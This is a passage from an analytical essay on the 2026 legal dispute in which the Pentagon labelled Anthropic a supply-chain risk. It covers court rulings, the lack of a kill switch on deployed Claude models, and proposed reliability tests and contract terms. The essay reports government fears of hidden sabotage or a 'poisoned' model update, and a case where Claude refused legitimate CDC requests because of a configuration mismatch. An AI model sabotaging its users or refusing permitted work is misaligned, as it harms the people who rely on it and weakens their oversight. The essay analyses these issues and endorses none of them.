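The government's own lawyers made an argument that helps Anthropic on this point. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Judge Gregory Katsas made a similar point at a hearing in May: "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The lawyers were worried about hidden sabotage, which is harder to find than ordinary mistakes, but a buyer that can't evaluate a model well will also struggle to show that the model picks the right targets.

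### Who may decide?

The department's case on authority was stronger. In its view, a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company wanted an "operational veto". He cited a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Writing for a conservative policy institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves the military unsure whether the tools will be available when it needs them.

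Anthropic conceded much of this. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and may choose another supplier, and he offered to help with the transition. The company denied asking for a role in approving operations. Before the designation, Amodei had confirmed to the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had questioned. The two sides still disagreed about whether a supplier may refuse to sell its model for certain lawful uses, and whether the government may go beyond buying elsewhere when a supplier refuses.

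As its main evidence, Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington in its brief of 22 April that once Claude is running on the department's classified systems, the company has no access to it, cannot see how people use it and cannot alter it or switch it off. The company can influence a model only before deployment, and the government tests each model before approving it. Axios' *Anthropic* summed this up as having no "kill switch".

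The two bans were therefore part of the permitted scope, and Anthropic could not enforce them on the running system. This is a good reason not to fear that the company might shut Claude down in the middle of an operation, but it also means that Anthropic could not have detected a breach of either ban.

A provider can still shape what a model refuses by training it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One known case looks more like a mismatched configuration than a veto. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model instead of the government version, and the model refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

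The government changed its argument when faced with the evidence about access. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk of model updates, and the government's lawyers eventually said that access to deployed models was not the department's "true concern". The department feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version. The retailer has a milder form of this problem, because anyone who wants a better model has to trust or test each new version.

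### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one of the two designations. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She held that the law, which concerns adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also noted that the department and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before use, and that the government had not explained in its record why those tests would miss hidden flaws. Many other software suppliers could also slip something harmful into an update. She added that the department remains free to choose its suppliers.

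On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it defines risk more broadly, to include "manipulating" a product. The majority reasoned that this definition requires no bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models did not persuade the majority, because the company shapes each new version through training and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

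This fairly describes how customers depend on a provider, but it would apply to every provider of general models. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of a supplier's restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in effect for now. Neither court had to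 decide whether Claude is reliable enough for any weapon.

### What would settle each issue

A shared test could settle much of the argument about reliability. The department and Anthropic could choose one narrow task, such as telling military trucks from ambulances in drone footage, and fix the model version, the surrounding software and the acceptable error rate in advance. They might base that rate on how often trained crews make the same mistake. If the limit were 1 error in 10,000, the model would have to get 30,000 independent cases right without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that it met the limit. An evaluator with security clearance and no stake in the result would need help from both sides, because the department has the footage and Anthropic knows where its models tend to fail.

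If the model failed, the department would have its own reason to avoid the use, even if the contract allowed it. If the model passed, Anthropic would have to drop its reliability objection for that task or explain what the test had missed. The result would not cover new enemy tactics, such as painting red crosses on trucks, and each new model version would need its own test.

Testing cannot determine who should decide. If the full appeals court rehears the case, it can settle what the 2018 law allows the government to do to a supplier that refuses, but not whether the refusal was wise. Congress could go further and decide whether suppliers to the military may restrict lawful uses at all. It could also limit autonomous weapons or the purchase of Americans' data. "All lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had banned, and suppliers would have less reason to write their own restrictions.

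Most integrators can settle these questions in a contract before they become disputes. The table lists terms that the invented retailer and its provider might agree on.

| Term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The provider keeps each version available for at least a year, and for 90 days alongside its successor | The retailer can compare old and new actions on the same emails |
| The provider gives 14 days' notice of changes to safeguards, with the topics affected, except in an emergency | The refusals about batteries would not come as a surprise |
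| The retailer may run its own tests on a new version before release | The provider learns about failures while it can still fix them |
| The retailer reports new tools, languages and purposes | The provider can warn of known weaknesses |
| Each side names the uses it will not accept, and the notice it must give before adding one | Neither side discovers a forbidden use after building a product around it |

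The last term would not have prevented the Pentagon dispute, because the department knew about both bans and had accepted them for more than a year before it changed its mind. The contract would also need to specify what happens when one side wants to change the terms, including how long the old terms stay in force and who pays for the move to another supplier.

Suppose the provider says its model is not reliable enough to handle refunds in Polish, and the retailer disagrees. The retailer's staff can run the agent on 3,000 Polish emails with the payments tool disconnected and count the mistakes. If the result is good and the provider still forbids the use, more testing won't help, and the retailer will have to negotiate or find another model.
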